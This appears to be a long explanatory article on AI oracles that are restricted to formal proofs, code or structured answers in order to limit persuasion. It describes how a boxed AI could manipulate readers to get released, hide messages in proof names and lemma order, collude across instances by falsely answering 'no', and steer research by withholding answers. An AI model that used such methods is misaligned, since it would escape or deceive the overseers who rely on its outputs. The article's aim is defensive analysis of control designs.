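# Restricting AI research outputs to formal proofs, code and structured answers to limit persuasion

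## What it means to restrict an AI to proofs, code and structured answers

Output restriction is a way of using an AI system whose honesty nobody can vouch for. Instead of free prose, users accept only three kinds of output: a formal proof, written in a logical language so exact that a program can check every step; a computer program, which they can test or verify; or an entry in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list. They hope to get research help from a powerful system while giving it little opportunity to persuade its readers of anything. The idea belongs to AI safety, but most of the tools come from mathematics and software engineering, where people built proof checkers for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

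A mathematician might ask such a system whether a conjecture holds. If it answers in prose, she may receive ten pages of argument that she can check only by reading them. The system chose everything she reads, including the order of the points, the reassuring tone at the difficult step, and the remark that experts consider this part routine. If it must answer with a formal proof, she receives a file and runs a checker that accepts or rejects it. She may not understand why the proof works, or even read it, but if the checker accepts, she knows that the formal statement in the file follows from the axioms.

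### Why confinement to answers leaves a problem

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An oracle has no robots, factory or network connection, which removes many ways of doing harm. It is also easier for people to agree on what an oracle should do. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, observes that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acts by itself, but could all accept that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

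The oracle can still act through the people who read its answers, though. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call this social engineering, a computer security term for getting past a defence by manipulating the people who run it. "An advanced OAI [oracle AI] can literally offer us the world", they write, in a passage that Sarma and Hay (2017) quote at length in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. Such a system could guess each person's weaknesses and find the argument that makes giving it more power look both moral and profitable. It could also play on rivalries inside the institution that runs it. Altruists would be as vulnerable as anyone else, because it could offer them an end to war or disease.

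Early evidence that a boxed AI could persuade people to release it was thin. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played such an AI in text conversations with volunteers, who would earn ten dollars if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five games, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Five games between humans for ten dollars cannot support any estimate of how often an AI would succeed, but they do count against the confident view that text alone is harmless.

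An answerer can also become persuasive without any plan to escape. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or approval training for short. People rate answers or pick the better of two, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The rating is the only training signal. Correct answers tend to be rated highly when raters can tell right from wrong, but when they can't, a confident wrong answer is rated as highly as a correct one, and perhaps higher than a correct one full of doubts. Over many rounds, training can therefore improve both accuracy and the appearance of accuracy, in proportions that depend on how good the raters are. Experiments have since measured this effect on human judges. Answers to research questions are especially hard to rate, because nobody yet knows the correct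 ones.

One way to limit persuasion is to shorten the AI's answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes an oracle that can return only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and argues that social engineering would then take considerably longer. Allowing more possible answers, such as a probability to three significant figures, leaves more room for a hidden message, although users may need fewer follow-up questions. But even a one-word answer can influence people through its content, for example by pushing research in a particular direction. Proofs and programs don't fit this approach well, because they can run to thousands of lines. The case for their safety depends on having software decide whether the answer is good, so that nobody has to be convinced by it.

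### Formal proofs and the kernel

People write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, the best known being Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians who use Lean, which dates from 2013, rewrite their proofs as code that the software can verify (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). For a long time this took too much work for most purposes. Sarma and Hay noted in 2017 that a formal proof is often harder to construct than even the most rigorous ordinary proof, so the main users were makers of critical software and of hardware, where a mistake can mean a costly recall. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, points out that the labour is no longer such an obstacle if an AI produces the result and the formal proof together. If the AI gets the proof wrong, the proof assistant rejects it.

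A single line from Lean's *Natural numbers*, a page of the software's documentation, is enough to see the parts:

```lean
theorem ex : 5 - 10 = 0 := rfl
```

Here `ex` is only a name. The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that both sides are equal because they compute to the same value. Lean first fills in the kind of number, which the line leaves out. It treats a numeral as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) unless something in the line requires otherwise. The completed statement and proof then go to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. The kernel computes 5 − 10, gets 0, compares that with the right-hand side and accepts the proof.

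Lean correctly accepts `5 - 10 = 0` because subtracting one natural number from another must return a natural number. There are no negative natural numbers, so the subtraction stops at zero. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* lists 8 − 20 = 0 and 5 / 0 = 0 among its examples. If the author had written `(5 : Int) - 10`, which specifies integers, the result would be −5, and the kernel would reject the same one-word proof that it equals 0.

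Serious proofs are much longer, and people build them with tactics, commands that construct pieces of a proof automatically. For example, to prove that n < n + 1 for every natural number n, a user can call the induction tactic, which splits the task into showing that 0 < 1 and that the claim for any number i implies the claim for i + 1. Because some tactics are large programs, and large programs have bugs, every tactic must output a proof term, a complete record of the argument in the core logical language, which the kernel checks from scratch. If a bug produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system as a whole, according to Lean's manual. Rocq's manual describes the same division between tactics and kernel. In both systems, a statement is a type, which in programming is a description of permitted values, and a proof is a value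 of that type, so checking a proof means type checking.

Under what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, a small program that anyone can inspect, the kernel, should be enough to check the proofs. Naskręcki writes in the course notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that the aim is to "concentrate" trust in a small amount of code, since no design eliminates the need for it. An untrusted AI can then supply proof terms, and its honesty does not affect whether they are valid, provided that the kernel is sound and the file cannot interfere with the checking. Neither condition is guaranteed. For instance, the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) record a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted.

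### What a person must still read

The kernel checked whether `rfl` proves `5 - 10 = 0` for natural numbers, but not whether the author wanted natural numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. A specification is the formal statement of what a proof must prove or a program must do. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification means and what people wanted.

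Ordinary users misread formal statements even when no AI is trying to mislead them. In a thread in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2022), the archive of a Lean users' forum, one user objected to a statement containing n − 1000 until others explained that the subtraction stops at zero. Two years later, another contributor to the forum (2024) called this convention a common beginner "gotcha". The convention is well documented and harmless to people who know it, but a reader who doesn't can mistake a correct line of Lean for a different claim.

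The arrangement is still attractive because a statement can be much shorter than its proof. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The statement fits on a line, while the proof takes hundreds of pages that few people can audit. He argues that the kernel should check the proof and a person should check the statement, and that the person's job is dramatically less work. That is surely right for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the example is about as favourable as possible because the statement uses only powers and addition. A theorem about a recently invented mathematical structure may have an equally short statement that depends on many earlier definitions, which the reader also has to check. Miranda accepts this and asks a person to keep in mind the statement,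 the definitions and the assumptions. He gives no measurements of how long that takes or how often people get it wrong.

It also matters who writes the statement. If the mathematician writes it herself, the gap can only come from her own mistakes. If the AI translates her question into Lean (autoformalization), it can widen the gap, by accident or deliberately, and then give a valid proof of something she never asked. Miranda thinks a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

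*Validating a Lean Proof*, from Lean's developers, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as code from someone who is trying to mislead the user, and sets out stricter checks for that class. The usual sign of success in Lean is a pair of blue check marks beside the theorem, but these appear even if the proof relies on an earlier result left unfinished with the placeholder `sorry`. The user should therefore also list the axioms the theorem depends on and look for any beyond Lean's three standard ones. For high-stakes cases, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a file the AI cannot edit. Comparator then builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Outside the sandbox, comparator replays the proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem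 proved is the one in the user's file.

According to the manual, the user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator and the sandbox, and that the statement contains no human error. Better engineering can make the first four more reliable, but the reader has to check the statement for errors.

### Code, by test or by proof

A small program in *Lean*, a set of slides by Lean's creator, de Moura, shows how testing code differs from proving something about it. The program reverses a list. An empty list stays empty, and for any other list the program reverses everything after the first item and then puts that item at the end. To test the program, you run it on an input such as the list 1, 2, 3, and it returns 3, 2, 1. A proof can cover every input at once, and de Moura proves that for any two lists, joining them and then reversing gives the same result as reversing each one and joining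 them in the opposite order. When he claims that reversing 1, 2, 3 leaves it unchanged, Lean rejects the claim.

The Peterman Post opens an interview with de Moura with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. A program that always returned 3, 2, 1, for example, would pass the test above. But a program that returned the empty list for every input would satisfy the theorem, because both sides of the equation would be empty, and the simple test would catch that program. Adding the requirement that a list with a single item reverses to itself fixes the theorem, since only true reversal meets both conditions, but the checking software doesn't prompt anyone to add it. The missing condition is easy to find for a three-line function, but for a compiler, or for the code that trains another AI, writing a complete specification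 is a large part of the work.

Most software is tested but not formally proved correct. Sarma and Hay describe unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program, as something like automated checklists, theoretically trivial but very powerful in practice. They describe formal verification as a major undertaking in which the correctness proof is often harder to produce than the software. A restriction to "code" can therefore provide very different levels of assurance, depending on whether the code is proved correct or only tested.

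Code also poses a danger that has little to do with persuasion, because people run it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could produce brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside. Proving that a program's output is correct doesn't rule out harm outside the specification, such as a program that returns the right list but also sends data somewhere. Program files can also contain ordinary prose in comments and variable names, so a ban on free text has to cover those.

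### Structured answers

A structured answer is an entry in a form that the users designed beforehand, such as one option from a list, a number, a probability or a ranking. Software can confirm that the entry has the right format, but an entry in the right format can still be false. How easily it can be verified depends on the question. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but checking whether a drug candidate binds to a protein requires an experiment. If the AI gives a 70% probability for a single event, even the outcome will not show whether that figure was right.

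*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes spot checks for questions that people could answer themselves given enough time. Users collect the oracle's answers, then choose a random sample and work through it in full. They choose the sample after collecting the answers because an oracle that could tell which questions they would check could answer only those honestly. A thousand checked answers would give a good estimate of the oracle's reliability on the whole set, however large. The method does not work for questions that people could never answer alone, including many for which they would most want a superhuman assistant.

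### Mathematical software as a narrow oracle

Sarma and Hay suggest that primitive oracles of this kind have existed for decades. They distinguish the superintelligent question-answerer of the safety literature from a "domain-specific oracle", a component that answers questions in only one field. Their example is the computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or Maple, which takes an integral or an equation and returns an expression.

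Computer algebra systems make mistakes. Sarma and Hay show one that gives x = 1 as the solution of an equation whose left-hand side is undefined at 1, because one part of the software simplified the fraction before another part solved the equation. They worry that a larger AI containing such a system could exploit such flaws to give its users answers that are hard to verify. They propose combining computer algebra with proof assistants. In one experiment they cite, the proof assistant Isabelle set up a proof by induction that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for n ≥ 5, and the computer algebra system Maple expanded (x + 1)⁵ along the way. Neither program could solve the problem alone. The result is only as reliable as Maple's algebra, unless the proof assistant proves each simplification itself, as a system called HOLCAS does.

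A restricted AI resembles Maple in its output but not in what produces that output. Maple has no model of its user. A general AI that may return only Lean files keeps whatever it has learned about people, though it can't use that knowledge in prose. It still chooses which of many valid proofs to return, how to write a program that passes the tests, and which questions to leave unanswered. Whether the restriction is worth having depends equally on how much influence those choices give the AI over its users and on how much research help still gets through. The mathematician with her accepted file has received no explanation, no suggestion of what to try next, and no warning if she picked the wrong conjecture.

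## Theory: designs that leave the AI no choice of wording

When the checker accepts the file, the mathematician knows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not why the AI sent this file rather than another. Any provable theorem has infinitely many formal proofs, because an author can rename a variable, swap two steps that don't depend on each other, or prove something irrelevant along the way, and the checker will accept every version. An AI can therefore choose a valid proof that also encodes a message.

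### How much a valid proof can carry

The channel capacity of an answer is the number of bits an answerer can convey by choosing among the permitted answers. With N permitted answers, it is log₂ N bits. If a proof has k places where the author can freely choose between two options, it has 2ᵏ versions, and the choice among them conveys k bits. A place with four options adds two bits.

Long machine-written proofs contain many places where the AI can choose the wording. Suppose a proof has 10,000 intermediate results, and the AI names each one with a letter (h, a, t or u) followed by a serial number. Let h stand for 00, a for 01, t for 10 and u for 11. The names a1, h2, u3 and t4 then give 01001110, which is the letter N in ASCII, the standard code for text. The next four names can give another letter. The file has 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, possible versions, so the names alone can carry 20,000 bits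 (2,500 bytes), or roughly 400 words of English.

Capacity limits how much an AI can hide in a proof, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the hidden message is. Someone has to decode the names to read the message, and a mathematician who just runs the checker and files the proof away would never notice it. Another AI that reads the published file might. The AI could also write its message openly by naming a lemma `please_connect_me_to_the_internet`.

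### What cleaning removes and what it leaves

Users can run a proof through a cleaning program before anyone reads it. The program deletes comments, standardises the layout, and renames everything by a fixed rule, such as x1, x2 and so on in order of appearance. This reduces the 20,000 bits in the example's names to zero and removes readable slogans. Users don't need to trust the cleaning program to preserve the proof, since the kernel can recheck the cleaned file.

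The AI can also hide information in the order of the steps. Twenty lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is enough to encode 61 bits. Sorting the lemmas by a fixed rule removes that choice, and the program can also delete any lemma that the final theorem doesn't depend on.

Choices in the argument itself are much harder to remove. A theorem may have several different proofs, and no renaming rule will turn one into another. Some statements leave the AI even more choice. To prove that a whole number greater than 10 exists, the AI has to supply one, which could be 11 or a number with a million digits that encode a book. In programs, cleaning standardises the names, but the AI still picks the algorithm and the constants.

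The most drastic kind of cleaning is to throw the proof away and show the user only whether the checker accepted it. The AI can then influence only a single bit of what the user sees. If the mathematician only wants to know whether her conjecture is true, that may be enough.

### Christiano's search for a proof that nobody picked

One-bit answers can also recover a whole proof. In the LessWrong forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2010) described a way to do this with an AI that is hostile and far more intelligent than all human scientists combined. He pictured the AI as a genie in a bottle. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world, where it can do no harm, and the genie cares more about which of these happens than about anything else. The owner can also summon any number of new genies. In a real system, each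 genie would be a new instance of an AI that wants its operators to press a reward button before they press a punishment button.

The procedure has four parts:

1. The AI passes its candidate proof to a filter, which runs a proof checker and tells the owner only "yes" or "no". The filter accepts candidates for ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes. If the AI could choose the second at which the report came out, it would gain about nine bits per answer.
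2. The owner asks a first instance for a proof of length 1, a second instance for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner rewards each instance after a "yes" and punishes it after a "no".
3. The owner then asks new instances for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the answer is "no", the proof must begin with 1. Further instances settle the second digit, then the third.
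4. When every digit is fixed, the owner has the shortest proof the AI could find and, among those of equal length, the alphabetically first.

For example, suppose a theorem has no valid proofs of length 1 or 2 and exactly three of length 3: 011, 101 and 110. The first two instances fail and the third succeeds. There is a proof beginning with 0, so the next instance returns "yes". No proof begins with 00, so the second digit is 1. Since 010 is not a proof, the answer is 011. The AI cannot send 110 instead, even if it would prefer to.

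The toy search took six questions for three digits, and the method generally needs about two questions per bit. Trying every string would double the number of checks with each extra digit. Two questions per bit is still slow for long proofs, so Christiano gives a faster variant that needs about 80 questions for a proof of length a trillion. Repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths takes about 40 questions, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. Many proofs of the right length may remain, so the owner adds random conditions, each satisfied by half of all possible strings. If there are 1,000 valid proofs, ten such conditions leave about one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The owner doesn't know how many proofs there are, so finding how many conditions a proof can satisfy at once takes about another 40 questions. The last instance then sends the entire proof, and by then it should have only one to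 send. This variant gives the owner a random valid proof instead of the alphabetically first one.

Both versions aim at a canonical answer, the one valid answer that a fixed rule picks out, so that the answerer has no choice. As the commenter jimrandomh explained, the checker already guards against false proofs, and the canonical answer is meant to guard against the remaining danger, a correct proof with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

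Another commenter suggested that it would be simpler to ask for the shortest proof together with a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter could check both and print only the first. Christiano replied that even a very clever AI probably couldn't prove that it had found the shortest proof of a hard theorem. In principle a computer can check this by testing every shorter string, but a third commenter put the practical limit at around 2⁷⁰ strings, and any interesting proof would require testing far more. The owner therefore never learns whether the proof is the shortest, and the scheme relies on each instance having tried its best.

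### Why the scheme fails

An instance can fake a "no" by withholding a proof it has found, but it can't fake a "yes", because the filter requires a valid proof. A comment by jsteinhardt under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes how instances could all aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message, and say "no" whenever an honest "yes" would lead the search elsewhere. In the toy case, suppose they want to deliver 110. The instance asked for a proof beginning with 0 says "no", and so does the next one, asked about 10. Both accept punishment for this, and the search arrives at 110 even though the filter has worked perfectly.

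Christiano argued that no instance would make that sacrifice, because each cares most about its own release, a false "no" forfeits it, and nothing the others do later can make up for the loss. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked why an owner who could already motivate an AI to be honest would need the elaborate procedure, instead of just asking for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano answered that rewarding honesty normally requires the owner to recognise lies. In his scheme the only possible lie is "I found nothing", so the owner can simply punish every failure. I find no fault in that reply, but it covers only instances that weigh their own reward separately from everyone else's.

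Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that they might not, because instances in identical situations can predict one another's reasoning and so settle on a joint plan without communicating. The commenter jimrandomh countered that if avoiding punishment outranks everything else, an instance prefers universal honesty to universal lying and gains nothing from a joint plan. He doubted, though, that a real AI would have such tidy preferences. An AI that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment afterwards.

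The commenter cousin_it linked the problem to escape scenarios he had been discussing with Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory. In these scenarios, an AI that considers a wide range of possible worlds outside its box might conclude that people are running many similar AIs, and conspire with them or act just before a shutdown. Another commenter doubted this because the underlying model of reasoning requires unlimited computing power.

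About two years later, Wei Dai asked whether Christiano still believed in the scheme, and pointed to his own thought experiment, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In it, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, the paperclip agent controls a universe that could produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit is even, the staple agent controls a universe that could produce 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. Before either agent knows the digit, both would gain from a promise to hand over control, since each would exchange an even chance of 10¹⁰ of what it wants for an even chance of 10²⁰. The puzzle is whether the paperclip agent should still keep the promise if the digit turns out to be odd, when it would get nothing by doing so.

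Christiano's instances are in a similar position. In the honest version of the toy search, four of the six instances fail because the proof they were asked for doesn't exist, and the owner punishes them anyway. Before an instance starts looking, it doesn't know whether its proof exists. Wei Dai's comment says only that instances might commit at that stage to cooperating. One possible plan is that the instances that find a proof lie, the message frees an AI, and the freed AI compensates the instances that had no proof to find. An instance that reasons this way may accept the plan in advance and stick to it after finding a proof.

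Christiano replied, "This scheme doesn't work," and added a note to the post referring readers to remarks by Wei Dai and cousin_it. An earlier note had already described the gap, which was that nobody knew how to prove that a rational agent will do a particular thing. An AI that wants someone to press its reward button might even hold back because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that getting the real button pressed depends on its restraint.

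The objection defeats the guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular AI would collude. Decision theorists don't agree on when colluding would be rational. In the discussion of Wei Dai's problem, one participant argued that an agent who knows it has won should keep everything, then changed sides more than once and admitted they didn't know the answer. Wei Dai said he was similarly unsure. The owner can't rely much on a security argument that depends on how a superhuman AI would resolve that problem.

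Jsteinhardt suggested repairing the scheme by either giving the instances conflicting goals or asking only questions that have a unique answer. The second repair is more practical. For example, the instances could be asked to list a number's prime factors in increasing order. Multiplication and a primality test can confirm the list, and only one list is correct, so the instances can refuse to answer but can't steer by choosing among correct answers. Most theorems don't have unique proofs, so this repair gives up much of what the scheme was meant to deliver.

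### Thinning out the answers at random

Random conditions can also be useful without the chain of instances. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes that users require an answer to meet a condition based on a randomly chosen hash function, which scrambles any input into a short string. For example, users might accept only answers whose scrambled form begins with a certain number of zeros, which is easy to check. Suppose a task has a million acceptable answers, 100 of them dangerous, and one in 100,000 answers meets the condition. About ten acceptable answers would then meet it, and the chance that at least one dangerous answer does is about one in a thousand.

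The calculation depends on dangerous answers being rare. A critic of *How to safely use an optimizer* argued that they may be common, because giving the AI more freedom is a useful first step towards almost any goal. If half of the million answers involved that step, about five of the ten remaining answers would too. Fischer agreed that this is a limitation and said users should apply the method only to goals that most acceptable answers achieve without such steps.

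If the names in a formal proof contain 20,000 free bits, the AI can write its message in most of them and vary the rest until the file meets the condition. Users could tighten the condition, but if the AI can meet it only by trial and error, each extra bit also doubles the work for an honest AI, and a 40-bit condition takes about a trillion attempts. Random thinning therefore makes sense only after cleaning has removed nearly all the free choices.

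### The low-bandwidth oracle

Shorter answers avoid the problem of long proofs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, model an oracle as an agent that maximises its reward. They assume the worst case, in which at least one possible output would lead to the oracle's release and release brings the highest reward. An oracle free to choose any output would choose that one. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list that excludes every output users think might lead to escape. For general questions, users could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers. The estimate would be a guess, since nobody knows how few words a superhuman persuader needs.

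The oracle must also be designed to maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle must pick from a list the company whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, it receives a reward of (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank, and the episode ends. On a list of five, the best choice earns 1, the middle one earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0.

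Unfortunately, an oracle can make its own answer come true. If investors hear that it chose a certain company, they may buy the shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". Let R(o′) be the reward for answer o′, and let ∅ stand for a blank answer. A question is top answer preserving if

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)],

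where both sides range over the answers on the list. In words, the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether the oracle stays silent or speaks. Mathematical questions pass this test easily, since announcing that a number is prime doesn't make it prime. Questions about what to research often fail it, because money and talent follow the recommendation.

When an oracle chooses a research project from a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. They allow the comparison to be entirely subjective, which makes the design far more widely applicable but also brings back human approval as the reward. The oracle can't argue for its project, but it can choose one whose results will impress the people making the comparison.

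Splitting a question between oracles creates another danger. Suppose users are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, and their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, all safe, but there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody has shown that those are safe. If the users can verify the first half before they run the second oracle, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down, so it has nothing to gain from colluding. If they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles can gain from a dangerous message that releases them both. Christiano's scheme allows this early verification only for some answers, since his filter can verify a "yes" at once but never a "no".

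The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to remove the motive for manipulation and puts no limit on the length of answers. Usually, the oracle answers, receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. On a few occasions, chosen at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by trying to influence readers.

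Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. They assumed that publishing a prediction would change the actual profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. The experiment illustrates the mathematics but is little evidence of whether a capable AI would stay honest. It does show the design's limitation, which is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This doesn't matter for a question about prime numbers, but it makes the answer misleading for one about share prices, which a public prediction can change.

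### Choosing whether to answer

Even if a question has a unique answer that software can verify, the AI can decline to give it, and an observer can't tell refusal from inability. The commenter apophenia raised this point under Christiano's post, noting that an AI can prove that a puzzle has a solution by supplying one, but often has no comparable way to prove that there is none. The AI can therefore convey up to one bit per question by choosing whether to answer. Over a thousand questions, that is up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence or two.

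The AI can use those bits without a code. Suppose the mathematician submits twenty conjectures that the AI could prove. It can answer any subset of them, which gives it more than a million patterns to choose from. She will probably build on the results she gets and drop the conjectures that seem too hard. By withholding proofs, the AI could push her towards one branch of mathematics for years, even if every file she received was correct.

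Users can limit this influence by setting a maximum number of questions in advance. A limit of 100 questions, for example, caps it at 100 bits. They can also include problems whose solutions they already know and check whether the AI withholds any. That would expose an AI that often withholds solutions, but not one that recognises the test problems or withholds solutions only to problems humans can't solve. Users could also retrain the AI after every failure, but this would punish honest failures too, and such punishment gave Christiano's instances a reason to conspire.

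Removing the blank answer from the list doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that has to choose an entry can choose a wrong one. Users are then no better off unless they can check the answer.

### Probabilities from the Scientist AI

Few research questions have answers that software can check. For the rest, a probability is an obvious structured answer, and it can carry little information. A probability given in steps of 0.001 has 1,001 possible values, or just under 10 bits. But no proof checker can verify that 0.7 is right, so users have to trust how the developers trained the system.

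LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a system of this kind. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its two components. An estimator gives probabilities for statements such as "this drug will effectively treat this disease". A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, which the estimator must approve. The designers want the estimator to have no preferences about what happens in the world. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided the estimator assesses them neutrally.

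Two features of the training are supposed to make the estimator neutral. Contextualization rewrites the training text to attribute claims to their sources. For example, "the Sun goes round the Earth" becomes "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth". The second statement is true, and the estimator must still infer whether Ptolemy was right. Consequence invariance means that no training signal may depend on a prediction's effects on the world. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning from the results of the system's outputs, including training on human approval.

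A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a bank's customers will stay calm if the estimator publishes a 5% probability of a bank run, and panic if it publishes 95%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so an estimator that chose between them would decide whether the bank survives. If it ignored its own influence, it would make systematic errors instead.

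Fornasiere and colleagues borrow an idea from work on counterfactual oracles. During training, the developers ask what the probability of an event would be if the system announced a given number, and repeat this for different numbers. If several announcements would be self-consistent, a fixed rule selects one as the canonical answer without regard to the consequences, for example by choosing the one that commits the least about the future. The designers say getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

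A non-technical overview from March 2026 presents the Scientist AI as a promising path to powerful, transparent and safe systems, and says it could provide a guardrail for other AI agents. The overview contains no measurements. It says that work is under way and that each component will be tested at increasing scales. Until results appear, the Scientist AI remains a research programme and does not show that a neutral estimator is possible. It also restricts output only partly. The estimator's probability is a structured answer, but any argument from the generator that reaches a reader is prose, and its safety depends on whether the estimator can recognise manipulation.

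### What each design assumes

All of these designs assume that the AI has no way out except through its answers. Beyond that, they depend on quite different things:

| Design | The AI's motives | Isolation between runs | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned proofs | No assumption, but free choices remain | Needed if messages could build up over many proofs | A sound kernel and a cleaning program that works |
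| Christiano's search | Each instance puts its own reward above anything a freed AI could offer | Instances don't coordinate, even by predicting one another | A sound filter that reveals one bit at a fixed time |
| Random thinning | No assumption, but dangerous answers must be rare | Needed if answers could combine into a message | A sound test of both the answer and the random condition |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | The oracle cares only about its next reward | Users settle each reward before the next run | A safe list and a reliable way to score answers |
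| Counterfactual oracle | The oracle cares only about reward within its episode | Users don't put a hidden question to a second oracle | An automated scorer that the oracle can't manipulate |
| Scientist AI | The estimator has no preferences about consequences | Training gives no feedback on the effects of predictions | An accurate estimator, since no proof checker applies |

The assumptions about motives are the weakest part, because people turn to restricted output when they can't verify what an AI wants. Assuming a sound checker is more modest, although the kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed in 2026 counts against a 2010 claim by one of Christiano's commenters that bug-free checkers already existed. Users can assume the least about motives by asking a limited number of questions that have unique, checkable answers. They then rely mainly on the checker, and the AI controls at most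 one bit per question, plus whatever influence the correct answers have by themselves.

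## Theory: what research could still be done with such answers

An AI that may answer only a limited number of checkable questions has little influence over its users, but somebody has to think of the questions. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky argues that thinking of the questions is most of the research in his field.

### A safe oracle with nothing useful to prove

The piece is a dialogue, and its second half is only an outline. Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob wants to know how much safer this is than an AI that acts in the world, and what people give up for that safety. He thinks a powerful AI is worth building if it can protect the world from other powerful AIs, and an AI that could build its own machines might be able to do that. If people ask the oracle how to build those machines instead, they bring back the danger they were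 trying to avoid.

Alice adds restrictions one at a time. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link to Earth, and Bob points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the people who read its answers. She decides not to tell it about people, but it might deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits each answer to a few bits and releases it at a fixed time, as Christiano's filter does.

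Bob now asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. The answer takes only one bit, but people would act on it, so a hostile AI could pick the policy that lets another hostile AI take control. Alice therefore gives up on policy questions. In her last design, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and prints 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier so that nobody ever sees the proof.

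Bob admits that this might work, but says it is now useless. Alice protests that it could settle whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof, and that it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob replies on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works on the mathematics of AI safety. He says most of its researchers' work is thinking up the theorems, and they have almost never had a precise one whose truth they were waiting to learn, "except for maybe 7 days at a time". If they had owned Alice's box from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by a week or a month.

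Alice next suggests letting the AI propose theorems. It might, for example, show them the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors and justify trusting them. Bob refuses because the verifier could confirm a theorem about such a design but couldn't detect whether the design also contained a trap that would one day let a hostile AI take over. An AI that chooses its own theorems has many ways to influence how people build future AIs, even if every theorem is true.

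Yudkowsky calls a box useless if it can't prevent a catastrophe. A box that put several branches of mathematics decades ahead would still be enormously valuable by any ordinary standard. His figure of a week or a month is one institute's recollection, from a young field whose researchers were still looking for the right definitions. Number theorists and chip designers, by contrast, have long lists of precise statements they would like to settle.

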